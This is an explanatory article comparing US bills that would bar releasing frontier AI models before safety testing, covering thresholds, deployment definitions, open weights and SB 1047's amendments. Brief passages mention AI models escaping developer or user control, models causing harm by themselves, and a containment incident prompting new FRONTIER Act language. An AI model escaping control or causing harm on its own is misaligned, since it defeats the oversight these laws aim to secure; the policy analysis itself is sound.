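# US bills that would bar releasing a frontier AI model until safety testing is done

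## What a release condition is and how a bill changes on its way to law

A release condition is a clause in a bill or statute that bars a company from deploying an AI model unless the model or its developer meets a stated safety requirement. Since 2023, state legislators and members of Congress have proposed release conditions for the most capable models. They aim to prevent the untested release of models that could help cause mass deaths or billion-dollar damage. Most of these clauses were narrowed or removed before the bills became law. Members of Congress again proposed stronger ones in late 2026.

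Of two versions of one New York act, only the earlier has a release condition, a clause that can forbid a release. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), the text that passed the legislature that June, barred a large developer from deploying any frontier model if doing so would pose "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". The text that replaced it, the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, requires a developer to publish a report "before, or concurrently with, deploying" a new model. If a company's own tests showed that its model gave expert help with nerve agents even with safeguards in place, releasing that model would almost certainly have broken the June 2025 rule. The later publication rule would let the company post its report and release the model the same afternoon, provided the report was truthful and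 the company had kept to its own safety document.

### The terms

A frontier model is a general-purpose model at the edge of current capability. Because that edge moves, most bills use the total amount of computation used in training as a stand-in, with a threshold of more than 10^26 operations, where an operation is one step of arithmetic. A chip performing 10^15 operations a second would take about 3,200 years to reach that total, and ten thousand such chips running continuously would take a little under four months. New York's June 2025 text paired this threshold with a computing cost above $100 million. The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill of July 2026, counts both the original training run and later substantial modifications towards the same 10^26, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section Summary* (2026).

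A safety evaluation tests whether a model can do something dangerous and whether its safeguards hold. The June 2025 text is unusually specific about what developers had to test for, including misuse, modification, escape from the control of the developer or user, and use of the model to create another frontier model. New York's current text covers a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than fifty people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident.

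A safety framework is a document explaining how a developer assesses severe risks and what it does about them before release. It typically sets capability thresholds that trigger concern, describes the safeguards that apply above them, and specifies who reviews the results before the company decides to deploy. The major developers were publishing such documents before any state required them. *Toward a Federal Framework*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, compares nine state bills, international codes and industry schemes. It found a framework of this kind in all nine bills.

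Deploying a model usually means making it available to someone outside the company. New York's June 2025 definition also included the company's own use of the model, except for development and testing, but the current definition leaves out internal use. Both versions exempt access for evaluation. Without that exemption, a ban on deployment before testing would also prevent outside testers from accessing the model before release.

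The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute, is the part of the US Commerce Department that tests AI models. CSIS reports that by mid-2026 CAISI had agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate their models before release. Those agreements do not replace a statute. *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), an analysis by the law firm DLA Piper, explains that a federal draft of June 2026 would give CAISI a statutory basis and a director appointed by the Commerce Secretary.

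### Five kinds of clause

Bills that try to control the release of frontier models rely on five kinds of clause, often in combination.

- Developer certification: the developer must itself determine that a model meets a safety requirement and certify this to the government.
- Ban above a stated risk: the statute forbids the release of any model that would create more than a described level of risk.
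- Prior testing or approval: release must wait until a government body, or an assessor licensed by one, has tested the model or given permission.
- Stop order: the developer may release without asking, but an official or a court can order it to withhold, restrict or shut down the model.
- Duty to publish and follow a framework: the developer must publish its safety framework and keep to it.

A stop order is not a release condition in the strict sense, because a developer may lawfully release a model until an official issues the order. That official must spot the danger in time.

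A duty to publish and follow a framework also leaves release lawful by default, and it lets the developer write its own test. It can still come close to a release condition. New York's current act requires a large developer to follow its framework, so a company that has promised there to withhold any model above some threshold breaks the law if it releases one. But the company chooses the threshold and may change it, as long as it publishes the revised framework and a justification within thirty days.

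New York's current act also bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless they have a current disclosure statement on file and have paid their share of the regulator's costs. This is not a safety-testing requirement, although it could be mistaken for one on a quick reading. The statement covers the company's names, addresses, owners and contact persons, and does not address what the model can do.

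### Five questions to put to any clause

The labels above sort clauses only roughly, and two clauses with the same label can differ greatly in force. To judge a clause, a reader needs to know what act it bars, what must happen before the bar is lifted, who decides whether that has happened, what standard they apply, and what happens if the clause is violated.

These bills usually bar deployment, so what they cover depends on how they define it. A ban on making a model available to third parties does not stop a company from running the model internally for months. The SAFE AI Act, a federal draft of December 2026, would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal as well as external deployment, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

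Some clauses lift the bar on release after a definite event, such as a completed test or the grant of a licence, so the developer knows when it may proceed. New York's June 2025 ban named no such event and applied for as long as the risk would be unreasonable. This approach spares the state from having to approve releases, but it leaves the developer unsure whether it may release its model.

The bills differ widely on who decides whether a model can be released. A draft of SB 1047 in the California Legislature would have required developers to send annual certification reports to a new state office, the Frontier Model Division. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025 would require testing by a Department of Energy programme before a model reaches the market, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Senator Adam Schiff's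 MONITOR Act of December 2026 would require approval before release. Hashim and colleagues note that it would leave the examination to independent verification organizations (IVOs), which are private assessors licensed by the government. New York's June 2025 ban had the developer judge first and let the attorney general contest that judgment in court.

The statute may set the standard itself or leave it to an agency to write later. A statutory standard such as "unreasonable risk" can be used from the day the law takes effect, but its exact meaning is unclear until a court interprets it. Agency standards can be more precise and easier to update, but they take time. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures, for example, would not apply for 18 months.

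A key remedy for breach is an injunction, a court order to do or stop doing something. A rich developer can pay a penalty and leave its model on the market, but an injunction can stop it from doing so. New York's June 2025 text let the attorney general seek both civil penalties and injunctions.

### How the text changes

A bill normally goes first to a committee, where the sponsor can have it amended before the full chamber votes. New York marks each amended print with a letter, so S. 6953-B is the second amended version of S. 6953. The New York State Senate's earlier print, S. 6953-A, required an annual outside audit and protected employees who reported dangers, but print B dropped both provisions. The sentence banning unreasonably risky deployment is identical in both prints, but print B narrowed the ban by changing a definition, so comparing only the ban's wording would miss the change.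 Print A counted harm inflicted by a third person if the developer had made it substantially easier or more likely, while print B counted it only if, among other things, that person's conduct was a reasonably foreseeable, probable consequence of the developer's activities.

A bill that passes both chambers goes to the governor, who can sign or veto it. Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024 and then convened a working group to devise another approach (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53 (Wiener)*, 2025). Senator Wiener, who had introduced SB 1047, then introduced SB 53, a disclosure bill, and Newsom signed it a year after the veto.

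New York governors have a further option, the chapter amendment. The governor signs the bill on the understanding that the legislature will promptly pass a second law changing it, and that second law can change nearly everything. While the RAISE Act awaited signature, the Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025) listed the deployment ban first among the act's differences from SB 53. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, and the chapter amendment then repealed the whole article and replaced it with one that lacks the ban. AGORA's legislation database entry, *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)*, can mislead researchers because it lists the act as enacted but describes it as prohibiting deployments that pose critical harm risks, which fits the text of June 2025 and not its replacement.

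In Congress, people are usually confused about whether a bill exists yet. An outline describes what a bill will do but has no operative text, so nobody can check its definitions. The SAFE AI Act was an outline on November 19, 2026, when the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs published *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) and one sponsor, Representative Don Beyer, said the sponsors were still seeking input on the wording. About two weeks later it was a discussion draft, which has full statutory language but which no member has introduced. The Institute for Law & AI explains that the purpose of a discussion draft is to draw comments.

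An introduced bill, unlike a discussion draft, has a number and a formal place in the legislative process. The Great American AI Act appeared as a 269-page discussion draft on June 4, 2026, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Seven weeks later, its lead Republican sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, introduced the narrower FRONTIER Act as H.R. 9925, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The online commentary *Congress moves at tech pace* notes that the deadline for reporting incidents fell from 15 days in the draft to 72 hours in the bill.

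The present Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and any bill it has not enacted by then lapses. Sponsors who want to continue must reintroduce their bills under new numbers.

Two other federal proposals from 2026 rely on stop orders. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). A Senate draft would let the government block unsafe models, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026).

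The main bills, in order of their latest known step, stood as follows on December 5, 2026:

| Latest step | Bill | Kind of clause | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sept. 2023 | Blumenthal–Hawley framework (Congress) | Prior approval | Outline only |
| Sept. 2024 | SB 1047 (California) | Developer certification in early drafts; ban above a stated risk in the final text | Vetoed |
| Dec. 2024 | Preserving American Dominance in AI Act, S. 5616 (Congress) | Prior approval | Lapsed in January 2025 |
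| Sept. 2025 | SB 53 (California) | Duty to publish and follow a framework | In force |
| Sept. 2025 | Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (Congress) | Prior testing | Introduced |
| Dec. 2025, then chapter amendment | RAISE Act (New York) | Ban above a stated risk, replaced by a duty to publish and follow a framework | Enacted; due to take effect January 1, 2027 |
| By June 2026 | SB 315 (Illinois) | Duty to publish and follow a framework, with outside evaluation | Passed by the legislature |
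| By June 2026 | HB 4668 (Michigan); S. 2630 (Massachusetts) | Duty to publish and follow a framework | Under discussion in June 2026, per CSIS |
| June 4, 2026 | Great American AI Act (Congress) | Duty to publish and follow a framework, with IVOs | Discussion draft |
| July 23, 2026 | FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925 (Congress) | Duty to publish and follow a framework, with outside audits | Introduced; since revised |
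| July 23, 2026 | AI Kill Switch Act (Congress) | Stop order | Introduced |
| Sept. 2026 | Senate negotiators' draft (Congress) | Stop order | Under negotiation in September, per Stan |
| Dec. 3, 2026 | MONITOR Act (Congress) | Prior approval, with IVOs | Introduced |
| By Dec. 4, 2026 | SAFE AI Act (Congress) | Prior testing and stop order | Discussion draft |
| By Dec. 4, 2026 | FRONTIER Act, revised (Congress) | Stop order, with IVOs | Text published; not enacted |

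## Deciding which developers, models and uses the clause covers

A drafter has to settle coverage first, because even a strict condition doesn't apply to a model outside the definitions. Every text compared below starts with a threshold of 10^26 training operations. Most also set a dollar threshold, but they differ on whether to count training costs, the company's revenue or its total spending on AI.

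| Text | Model test | Money test |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, March 2024 | More than 10^26 operations, or similar expected performance | None |
| SB 1047, final | More than 10^26 operations | Training compute above $100 million |
| RAISE Act, June 2025 | More than 10^26 operations, or distilled from such a model for over $5 million | Training compute above $100 million |
| RAISE Act, current | More than 10^26 operations | Revenue above $500 million, for large developers only |
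| SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations | Revenue above $500 million, for large developers only |
| S. 2938 (Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act) | More than 10^26 operations | None |
| Great American AI Act, draft | More than 10^26 operations | Revenue above $50 million, for every frontier developer |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | More than 10^26 operations | None for the lowest tier. Large: revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI spending. Very large: above $5 billion and at least $10 billion |

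### What each measure catches and misses

A threshold based on training operations applies to the model itself, and a developer can estimate the count before training starts. As computing gets cheaper, more companies can afford 10^26 operations, so the law covers smaller firms over time. Meanwhile, better training methods let developers reach the same capability with fewer operations, so a dangerous model may fall below the threshold. The March 2024 draft of SB 1047 would have covered efficient models too, because it included any model that could reasonably be expected to perform similarly on common benchmarks, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024). But a developer might not have known whether the law applied until it had trained and tested the model. The final text dropped the performance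 test and added the cost test.

Cost tests keep small firms out, but they cover fewer models as computing prices fall. At 10^15 operations a second per chip, a training run of 10^26 operations takes about 28 million chip-hours. At $4 per chip-hour, the run costs $111 million, which is above the $100 million threshold in the final SB 1047, so the bill would have applied. At $2, the same run costs $56 million and would have fallen outside the bill. The developer would have to use about 1.8 × 10^26 operations to reach $100 million, so the effective compute threshold nearly doubles.

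Revenue roughly indicates whether a company can afford compliance, but it is a poor measure of what the company's model can do. The sponsors of SB 53 accepted a $100 million revenue threshold to avoid burdening smaller startups, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. A later Assembly analysis lists raising the threshold to $500 million among the changes made to address opposition. New York adopted the same figure in its chapter amendment, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

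A revenue test can miss a laboratory that has billions of dollars from investors but nothing yet to sell. California, New York and Illinois have all enacted frontier laws, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), and in all three the revenue test only separates large developers from the rest, so the laboratory would still have the lighter duties. The Great American AI Act draft required a minimum revenue for a company to count as a frontier developer at all, so the laboratory would have had none of the frontier duties. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* lists this difference first among the draft's departures from the state definitions.

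The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), in its July text, removed that floor from the lowest tier and used AI spending to help define the upper two. It counts money spent on development, training, fine-tuning, modification, security and evaluation, regardless of how the company accounts for it. It also combines the figures for a company and its affiliates over 36 months, which makes it hard to drop a tier by splitting the business. But a developer must meet both the revenue and the spending thresholds to move up, so a laboratory that spent $3 billion on AI over three years and earned $40 million would stay in the lowest tier.

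Representative Scott Franklin, a cosponsor, said in a statement from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office that tying coverage to AI investment spares smaller innovators. This is true of the audits and outside assessments, but the transparency and incident reports apply to anyone who trains a model above 10^26 operations, regardless of how much they spend.

Since every one of these numbers will age, the drafter also has to decide who may change them:

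- The later text of SB 1047 told a state agency to update the definition of a covered model by regulation every year from 2027, according to LegiPlex.
- SB 53 lost a similar power during amendment. The California State Assembly analysis records that the attorney general could no longer adjust by regulation which developers the bill covered, and that a state department would make yearly recommendations to the legislature instead.
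- Under the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), the Energy Secretary may propose a new definition, but it takes effect only if Congress enacts a joint resolution approving it.
- The FRONTIER Act lets a Commerce Department official raise the thresholds but not lower them. The official must take algorithmic efficiency into account, yet greater efficiency is mainly a reason to lower the compute threshold.

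A bill can also place duties on companies that do not develop models. CSIS notes that SB 1047 covered compute providers and auditors, while SB 53 and the RAISE Act cover only developers. The March 2024 draft of SB 1047 required operators of large computing clusters to identify any customer who rented enough capacity to train a covered model. It defined a large cluster as one capable of 10^20 operations a second. At full capacity, such a cluster could perform 10^26 operations in under twelve days.

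### Use inside the company

The usual definition of "deploy" excludes a company's own use of its model, so a ban on deployment would not restrict internal use. S. 2938 words this as giving access "outside the custody of the developer". The FRONTIER Act and SB 53, whose codified definitions appear on Counsel Stack, both refer to making the model available to a third party.

The RAISE Act of June 2025 counted internal use as deployment. The final text of SB 1047 barred using a model for anything other than training, reasonable evaluation or legal compliance if that use posed an unreasonable risk. An earlier draft of SB 1047 had applied to "commercial, public, or widespread use", which left it unclear whether use by several thousand employees counted as widespread.

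Other bills regulate internal use through separate duties. New York's current act requires large developers to send the state a summary of their internal-use risk assessments every three months. The FRONTIER Act has a similar quarterly duty and requires a large developer's safety framework to cover the decision to use a model internally. For very large developers, an IVO would also assess internal use. These duties inform the government but do not make the company wait for approval before it starts using the model. The SAFE AI Act draft would go further, with government tests before internal deployment.

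Internal use became an issue in Congress in the summer of 2026. Kelley (2026) reported in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* that Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a cosponsor of the bill, wanted new language on model containment after an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

Two details of the FRONTIER Act's definition of deployment would probably cause disputes. The bill counts affiliates when it measures a company's size but does not define "third party", so it is unclear whether giving a model to a sister company counts as deployment. It also exempts access given for the "primary purpose" of developing or evaluating the model, and a developer might describe a preview for thousands of paying customers as an evaluation. A drafter could prevent this by limiting the exemption to named testers under contract.

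### Modified and distilled models

Developers usually fine-tune a model after its first training run, meaning they train it further on new data. Other companies do the same if they can get access to it. The FRONTIER Act counts this later training towards its threshold, so a company that takes a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations and adds 2 × 10^25 of its own ends up with a frontier model.

This rule is less clear when the original model is already above the threshold. A startup might spend a few thousand dollars fine-tuning a published model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations. The total still exceeds 10^26, and it is debatable whether the startup has "trained" a frontier model and so become a frontier developer. The final SB 1047 avoided the problem with a second threshold. Anyone who used at least 3 × 10^25 operations to fine-tune a covered model, at a cost above $10 million, became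 the developer of a new covered model. Otherwise, the modified version was a derivative, and the original developer's duties extended to it.

S. 2938 has the widest rule, covering anyone who "substantially modifies" a covered system for use in commerce. It does not define the phrase or set a minimum cost, so a small firm that modified a published model could have to join the federal testing programme or be fined at least $1 million a day.

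Distilled models are harder to cover with a threshold based on the number of training operations. A developer distils a model by training a second, usually smaller one on its outputs, and the second model can keep much of the first one's ability with a small fraction of the computation. The RAISE Act of June 2025 covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million. The FRONTIER Act's definitions do not mention distillation, so the bill probably would not cover a distilled model trained with 10^24 operations.

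A company can also make a model riskier by changing how it offers the model. The FRONTIER Act treats a new feature, a new option for customers to fine-tune the model or the release of its weights as a substantial modification if the change calls for a fresh assessment of catastrophic risk. The developer must then publish a new transparency report. The test is somewhat circular, because someone has to judge the risk before knowing whether the law requires an assessment. The bill gives the Commerce Department 180 days to write clearer criteria.

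### Open weights

A model's weights are the numbers set during training. When a developer publishes them, anyone can download the model, run it, retrain it and remove its safeguards. If testers find a dangerous capability in a model that a company offers only through its own servers, the company can add a filter or withdraw the model. With open weights, the last useful time for a safety test is before release, because the developer cannot recall copies that others have downloaded, and a stop order could only prevent it from distributing more.

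Early drafts of SB 1047 required a developer to consider hazardous capabilities that would appear only after outside experts had fine-tuned its model, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee analysis. Unless the developer could rule out such capabilities, it also had to be able to carry out a full shutdown. Open-source developers objected that nobody can shut down a copy on a stranger's computer or foresee every change that strangers will make. They feared that companies would stop publishing model weights, which would hurt the universities and startups that build on them.

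The bill's supporters could point to amendments that met part of this objection. The final text limited the shutdown duty to models and derivatives under the developer's control, and the fine-tuning threshold moved responsibility for the most heavily modified versions to whoever modified them. Supporters could also reply that the bill did not ban open weights. It required developers to test whether a model would be unreasonably dangerous after tampering they could expect, such as cheap fine-tuning to remove safeguards.

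The objection to the shutdown duty was right, and the amendment largely resolved it. The objection to testing is weaker, because a developer who cannot control a model after release has more reason to test it carefully beforehand. But the rule would still burden open developers more, even though its wording was neutral, because a model that would be safe enough behind a company's own filters might fail the same test as an open release.

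Later texts deal with open weights more briefly. S. 2938 expressly includes open-source release in its definition of deployment, so its ban covers those releases. SB 53 dropped the shutdown duty. According to the earlier California State Assembly analysis, its amendments at one stage required developers only to disclose whether they could shut down a model under their control.

### Three developers above the line

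Suppose three developers have each trained a model using more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million of compute. Developer A spent $200 million on training, had $30 million in revenue last year, and spent less than $1 billion in total on AI over 36 months. Developer B had $700 million in revenue and spent $1.5 billion on AI over the same 36 months. Developer C had $20 billion in revenue and spent $15 billion on AI. Their main duties would be as follows.

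| Text | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, final | Safety protocol, shutdown capability, outside audit, no release at unreasonable risk | Same as A | Same as A |
| RAISE Act, June 2025 | Safety protocol, incident reports, no deployment at unreasonable risk | Same as A | Same as A |
| RAISE Act, current | Transparency report, incident reports within 72 hours | A's duties plus safety framework, internal-use summaries, disclosure statement | Same as B |
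| SB 53 | Transparency report, incident reports within 15 days | A's duties plus safety framework, internal-use summaries | Same as B |
| S. 2938 | Federal testing programme, no deployment without taking part | Same as A | Same as A |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Transparency report, incident reports within 72 hours | A's duties plus safety framework, yearly audit, registration, internal-use summaries | B's duties plus continuing assessment by an IVO |

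Developer A's position varies most across the texts. SB 1047, the June 2025 RAISE Act and S. 2938 would hold A to the same release condition as C. Under SB 53 and New York's current act, A needs no safety framework, so it has no published limits to follow. The FRONTIER Act treats A similarly, although the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan notes that the bill's emergency orders could reach any frontier developer. The Great American AI Act draft would have excluded A entirely because A's revenue was under $50 million.

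Yet A's model could be as dangerous as C's. It is therefore better to use the model test to determine who must meet a release condition, and to use company size only for audits, registration and routine reports. A would have to pay for safety tests before release, but a company that has just spent $200 million on training can usually afford them.

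## Having the developer certify safety: California's SB 1047

After deciding which models a clause covers, a drafter chooses the condition for releasing them. The cheapest option for the state is to have developers assess their own models and sign the result. California's SB 1047 is the fullest attempt at this. Senator Scott Wiener introduced it on February 7, 2024, and LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) lists ten amended versions before the legislature sent it to Governor Newsom on September 9.

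### What the positive safety determination did

SB 1047, as introduced, required a developer to decide before training a model whether it could make a "positive safety determination". This meant it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model would have a hazardous capability or come close to having one, allowing for a margin of safety and for later modifications. Hazardous capabilities were those that would make certain harms significantly easier to cause, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The bill is often misread as requiring developers to certify a model as safe before releasing it, but the certificate came at an earlier stage and had a different purpose.

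A developer that made the determination certified its basis under penalty of perjury and escaped most of the bill's duties. One that could not make it could still train the model, after adopting cybersecurity protections, a shutdown capability and a written safety protocol, unless an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained. When training ended, it had to test the model and could then try again to make the determination. The bill therefore left a developer three routes to release:

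| Developer's finding | Main duties | Release |
|---|---|---|
| Positive determination before training | Certificate under penalty of perjury | No restriction |
| Positive determination only after testing | Precautions during training, then a certificate | No restriction |
| No determination | Precautions during training, safeguards before release, yearly certificate | Allowed unless an unreasonable risk remained |

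The restriction in the last row came from a separate clause, section 22603(d)(3). It required the developer of a model without a determination to "refrain from initiating the commercial, public, or widespread use" of the model if an unreasonable risk remained that someone could use its hazardous capabilities to cause a critical harm. The California Senate Judiciary Committee listed the determination and this restriction as separate duties in its analysis for the April hearing.

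The filing deadlines also indicate that the certificate was not a permit. A developer that made its determination after testing could file the certificate up to 30 days after commercial use began.

An explainer by the bill's supporters, *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, told developers that they could open-source a covered model "so long as" they tested it and reasonably determined that it lacked highly hazardous capabilities. This was one lawful route, but the wording may have led readers to think it was the only one.

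As a shortcut, the bill let a developer make the determination before the model existed by comparing the planned model with existing ones. The developer could do this if its model would score lower on all the relevant benchmarks than a model that already had a determination, or than a smaller model that plainly lacked hazardous capabilities. A company two years behind its rivals could often have met this test, but one training the most capable model in the world could not, because there was no stronger model to compare it with.

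### How the wording changed

The table shows the most important changes to the certificate and the release clause. An Assembly committee had proposed the June 20 changes two days earlier.

| Version | Old wording | New wording | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 16 | Developer "shall determine" whether it can make a positive safety determination | Developer "may determine" whether the model qualifies for a "limited duty exemption" | The finding became optional |
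| June 5 | "reasonably exclude the possibility" of a hazardous capability | "provide reasonable assurance" that there is none | A lower standard of proof |
| June 20 | Limited duty exemption | Deleted | Every covered model carried the full duties |
| June 20 | "Refrain from initiating training" at an unreasonable risk | Deleted | The bill no longer barred training |
| June 20 | "Refrain from initiating" commercial, public or widespread use | "shall not use" commercially or publicly, or make available | An express ban, which arguably also covered models already on the market |
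| June 20 | Risk that "an individual" may use the model's hazardous capabilities | Risk that the model "can cause or enable a critical harm" | Added harm that a model causes by itself |
| June 20 | Optional accreditation of auditors | Accredited auditor's certificate before use or release, from 2028 | Added a prior check by an outsider |
| August | "reasonable assurance" | "reasonable care" | The duty now concerned the developer's conduct |
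| August | Certification under penalty of perjury | Statement of compliance | No new criminal liability |
| August | Frontier Model Division | Government Operations Agency and attorney general | No specialist office to read the filings |
| Enrolled | "can cause or enable" | "will cause or materially enable" | A narrower ban |
| Enrolled | Auditor's certificate before use or release | Yearly audit from 2026 | Audits began sooner but no longer held up a release |

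### Renaming the exemption, then removing it

Wiener himself renamed the determination a "limited duty exemption" in the April 16 version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), which LegiScan's *CA SB1047* (2024) records as an author's amendment. The new name was more accurate, since the determination had always worked as an exemption. Changing "shall" to "may" also let developers ignore the exemption if they did not want it. The full Senate passed the bill 32 to 1 on May 21.

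The bill had by then gained some protection for honest mistakes. A developer that wrongly claimed the exemption in good faith would still be in compliance if it reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model until it met the ordinary duties. For errors that came to light after those 30 days, the developer instead had to show that its original finding had been reasonable.

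Another amendment by the bill's author accidentally undermined the shortcut. The June 5 version, the California Legislature's *California Senate Bill SB1047* (2024), deleted the performance benchmarks from the definition of a covered model, but developers claiming the exemption still had to compare models on the benchmarks "relevant under" that definition.

Two weeks later, the bill no longer contained the exemption. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), an analysis for the June 18 hearing, quotes the California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill. The Chamber argued that developers had to test a model to know whether it qualified for the exemption, but could not train a model to test until they knew. It called this a "perpetual catch-22" that stopped companies from training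 frontier models at all.

A developer cannot test a model before training it, as the Chamber said. But the Chamber's conclusion was wrong, because a developer could adopt the precautions, train the model without the exemption, and then claim the exemption after testing the finished model.

The committee agreed that the timing was confusing. It also saw little sense in completely exempting some models above the compute threshold, since the bill was based on the assumption that such models were inherently risky. The committee voted 8 to 0 for the amended bill. The Chamber had complained that the exemption was a burden, but removing it left every covered developer with the duties it would have lifted.

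There is a good argument that this change raised costs without adding safety. Suppose a company spends $120 million on a model that is clearly weaker than several already on sale. Before the change, it could have just filed one certificate. Afterwards, it needed a safety protocol, a shutdown capability, a risk assessment, yearly certificates and eventually an outside audit. These requirements would prevent little harm if stronger models could already do everything the new one could.

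Some of the costs would have been small. The bill required protections appropriate to the risk, so the company could have written a short protocol explaining that its model was too weak to be dangerous. It would still have had to pay for the audits and the yearly paperwork.

Removing the exemption did add some safety where a developer was wrong about its own model. The release clause had not covered exempt models, so it did not stop a release when the developer's finding was reasonable but mistaken. After June 20, the ban applied to every covered model, whatever its developer believed.

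A better amendment would have kept the exemption for weak models, let developers claim it only after testing, and applied the release ban to exempt models too. The ban would have hardly burdened the developer of a harmless model, and the Chamber's complaint about timing would no longer have applied.

### Turning "refrain" into a ban

The same committee also changed "shall … refrain" to "shall not" in the release clause. It noted that "refrain" can mean holding back from a passing impulse, and argued that the bill might only have required developers to try their best not to release a dangerous model. A court would probably have read the original wording as a ban anyway, but the change removed the doubt with no downside.

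In one of two more important repairs, the committee extended the release clause to cover the risk that the model itself would use its capabilities to cause harm. The old release clause covered only the risk that an individual would misuse the model, while the training clause covered both risks. The earlier wording might therefore have barred a developer from training a model for a reason that did not bar its release.

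The committee also closed a loophole for copies. The bill exempted derivative models from most duties and defined them to include an unmodified copy, without requiring that someone else own it. A developer could therefore have avoided most duties by training a model, copying it to other hardware and releasing the copy. The amended bill made developers responsible for both covered models and their derivatives.

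The amendments also changed which harms counted. The earlier bill counted a harm only if it would have been significantly more difficult to cause without a covered model. The committee's staff pointed out that this might excuse a robot's stabbing spree, because the robot's maker could have used a knife instead. The amended bill excluded only harm from information that was already publicly accessible.

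That exclusion was still too wide, since much dangerous knowledge is technically public but scattered through specialist papers. In August the legislature limited the exclusion to information that an ordinary person could reasonably find. Nathan Calvin was then senior policy counsel at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which co-sponsored the bill. In *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, he wrote that harm from a model that combined obscure virology papers into instructions for a weapon, for example, would count.

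### From reasonable assurance to reasonable care

Amendments lowered the bill's standard of proof twice. At first, a developer had to reasonably exclude the possibility that its model had a hazardous capability, which, taken literally, is close to proving a negative. The June 5 version instead required "reasonable assurance" and specified that this did not mean full or practical certainty. A later version dropped the exemption but kept the phrase in the rules for safety protocols, which had to provide reasonable assurance that the developer would not produce an unreasonably risky model.

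In July, Anthropic wrote that it would support the bill if the legislature amended it. The company wanted the law to focus on developers whose carelessness led to a catastrophe, and it proposed treating the quality of a developer's safety protocol as evidence of whether the developer had taken reasonable care. The August amendments replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care" throughout. Calvin said this was because models can behave in unexpected ways and nobody can foresee every harm. He also noted that reasonable care is the most common standard in existing tort law, under which people sue over injuries.

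The "reasonable assurance" and "reasonable care" standards can lead to different results. Suppose a company tests whether its model can help a novice make a pathogen, and the outside experts who read the answers disagree. Under reasonable assurance, the company would need good grounds for saying that the model does not pose an unreasonable risk, and a split panel might not provide them. Under reasonable care, it would need to show that it had tested, consulted and added safeguards as a sensible company would have, which it might be able to do even if the experts never agreed.

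The enrolled text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), listed what a court should consider:

- the quality of the developer's protocol
- how faithfully the developer followed it
- how it compared with the protocols of developers of similarly powerful models
- how rigorously the developer had investigated and managed the risks.

Comparing a developer with other developers could have lowered the standard if the whole industry was careless. The bill guarded against this by making all the factors relevant but not conclusive.

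The change of standard did not alter the release ban, which had never included the words "reasonable assurance". The ban depended on whether the risk was unreasonable. According to the sponsors' *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, that means a risk that a reasonable person would not find reasonable.

A developer could therefore have taken every reasonable precaution during training and still have been forbidden to release the model because the remaining risk was too high. It is less clear how a court would have treated a developer that released a model after careful tests missed a serious danger, because the ban did not specify whether to judge the risk by what the developer knew, what it should have known, or what came out later. A drafter who copies the clause should choose one of these standards. Judging the risk by what the developer should have known is probably the fairest, because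 it does not reward a developer for failing to look for dangers.

### The end of perjury and of the Frontier Model Division

As introduced, the bill applied the penalty of perjury only to the certificate that a developer filed before training. By April 16, it also applied the penalty to the certificate filed after testing and the yearly certificate of compliance. In June, the startup investor Y Combinator and a group of startups warned that developers could go to jail simply for failing to foresee how others would misuse their software.

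This overstated the danger, because perjury requires a person to say something they know to be false. An honest forecast that turned out to be wrong would not have been perjury. The sponsors' summary describes the offence as intentionally lying on a business statement.

But the critics had a point about what the officer was certifying. After June, the bill required a senior officer to certify compliance with the whole section, including the ban on release at an unreasonable risk. Experts could disagree about whether a risk was unreasonable, so it would be very hard to prove that an officer had knowingly lied about it. The threat of perjury therefore probably worried honest officers more than it deterred dishonest ones.

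The August amendments turned the certificate into a "statement of compliance" and removed the penalty of perjury. Calvin notes that existing law on giving false documents to a public agency still applied. The statement's contents stayed much the same. The officer had to describe the harms the model might reasonably cause, how the safety protocol might be insufficient, and what the officer had read or done to check compliance.

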